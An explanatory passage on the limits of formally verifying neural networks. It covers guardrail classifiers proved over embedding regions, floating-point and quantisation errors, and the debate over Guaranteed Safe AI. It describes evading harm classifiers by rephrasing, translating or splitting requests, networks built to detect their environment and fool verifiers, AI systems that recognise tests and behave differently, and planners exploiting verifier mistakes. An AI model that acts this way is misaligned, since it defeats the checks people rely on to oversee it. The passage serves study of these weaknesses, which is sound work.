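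Timeouts now have their own category, so a new student could learn from labels that don't mix them with other results. The labels still cover only certain kinds of flaws. ESBMC, for example, detects memory errors and arithmetic overflows but not SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. A program with that weakness can pass, and a student that reproduced ESBMC's verdicts perfectly would also call it safe.

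### Harm as a region of an embedding space

Some properties have no definition precise enough for a verifier to check. Developers of language models use *guardrail classifiers*, networks that decide whether a request is harmful. Proving that such a classifier catches every harmful request would require a mathematical description of harm.

In 2026 researchers tried to get around this by using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network converts text into. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a verifier can try to prove that the classifier flags every point in a region around the embeddings of known harmful requests.

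The proof can be easy. Suppose the classifier flags an embedding $z$ whenever the score $w\cdot z+b$ is positive, and the region is a ball of radius $\rho$ around $c$. The lowest score in the ball is

$$w\cdot c+b-\rho\,\|w\|.$$

If the score at the centre is 1 and $\|w\|=2$, the classifier provably flags everything within a distance of 0.5. But a paraphrase of the same harmful request may lie 0.6 away and score −0.2, so the classifier doesn't flag it, even though the proof is still correct.

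Regions of this kind can miss harmful requests and include harmless ones. An attacker can rephrase a request, translate it or spread it over several innocent questions, and the results may lie far from any known example. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process may lie close to a violent request, and a proof that the classifier flags the whole region would guarantee a false alarm. Most points in the region do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences the "embedding gap".

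A larger region catches more paraphrases but also includes more harmless requests. Choosing its size requires examples that people have judged harmful or harmless, and testing the choice on new examples gives a statistical result. The proof is still useful against small changes to known attacks, but it doesn't establish that the classifier recognises harm.

### Exact numbers and computer numbers

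Even when the model and the specification are right, the proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers treat a network's weights and outputs as exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. The standard 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of the operations can depend on the chip and the software.

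Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such effects to build networks that detect which environment they are running in and change their behavior depending on it. Every verifier they tested could be misled this way. Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but that only guarantees correct bounds on the network computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed network's output can still fall outside those bounds.

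These networks were built to fool a verifier. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter most when a proof holds by a narrow margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for proofs with narrow margins in an ordinary trained network and found inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness.

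*Quantisation* causes larger errors. To save memory and power, engineers often store a network's numbers with only 8 bits, which allows 256 values. The braking student's output ranges from −16 to 20, so neighbouring values are 0.14 apart and rounding to the nearest one adds an error of up to 0.07. The proved margin of 0.12 would have to grow to 0.19, and further if the weights are rounded too. Rounding affects the slope more, because a rounded output stays constant and then jumps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a barrier filter that computed the slope from it would get no useful information.

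Using more bits does not reliably solve the problem. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, showed that a network can be robust at one number of bits and lose that robustness with more. A proof for the exact network also doesn't carry over to the quantised one, so engineers have to either verify the version they will deploy or include a proved limit on the rounding error in the original proof.

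### Proofs about advanced AI

The dispute over how much a proof about a model is worth now extends to AI safety in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the world model. The proof may bound a probability, for example by showing that the chance of a certain kind of harm is below one in a million.

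Supporters argue that testing alone is too weak for systems whose failures could be catastrophic, especially if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. They add that a world model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can allow for any braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s², and the proof then holds for every rate in that range. People can inspect and debate the model's assumptions, which they cannot do with the weights of a large network. While the system is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback if they differ. And since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, an untrusted AI could do most of the proof search.

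Critics reply that these proofs would be about symbols, and that connecting the symbols to the world is the hard part. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model in enough detail. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have, and precise measurements of the bodies it might enter. Dickson also doubts that advanced AI would help to build such models early enough to matter. Wide uncertainty ranges avoid false precision, but if a model allows for everything that might happen, the verifier may be unable to prove any useful plan safe. A monitor can also detect a problem too late. In the braking example, it might detect the worn tyres only when the vehicle brakes, and by then the vehicle may be too close to the wall to stop.

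Powerful planning strengthens the critics' case. A system that searches millions of plans for the best one the verifier accepts will tend to find plans that look good because of mistakes in the verifier's model. The same problem arises when an imperfect checker is used to choose the highest-scoring of many proofs, but here even a perfectly sound verifier doesn't prevent it.

The proposal is most convincing for systems with a narrow task, where engineers can measure the important quantities and the possible harms are few. Examples include limiting the speed of a warehouse robot or the dose from an insulin pump. For an AI system that talks to millions of people or designs new organisms, nobody has a world model whose errors they can bound, so a proof cannot quantify the real-world risk. Supporters think the research programme to build these models deserves far more money and effort. Critics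 expect it to fail for the threats that matter most, and no experiment has come close to settling the question.
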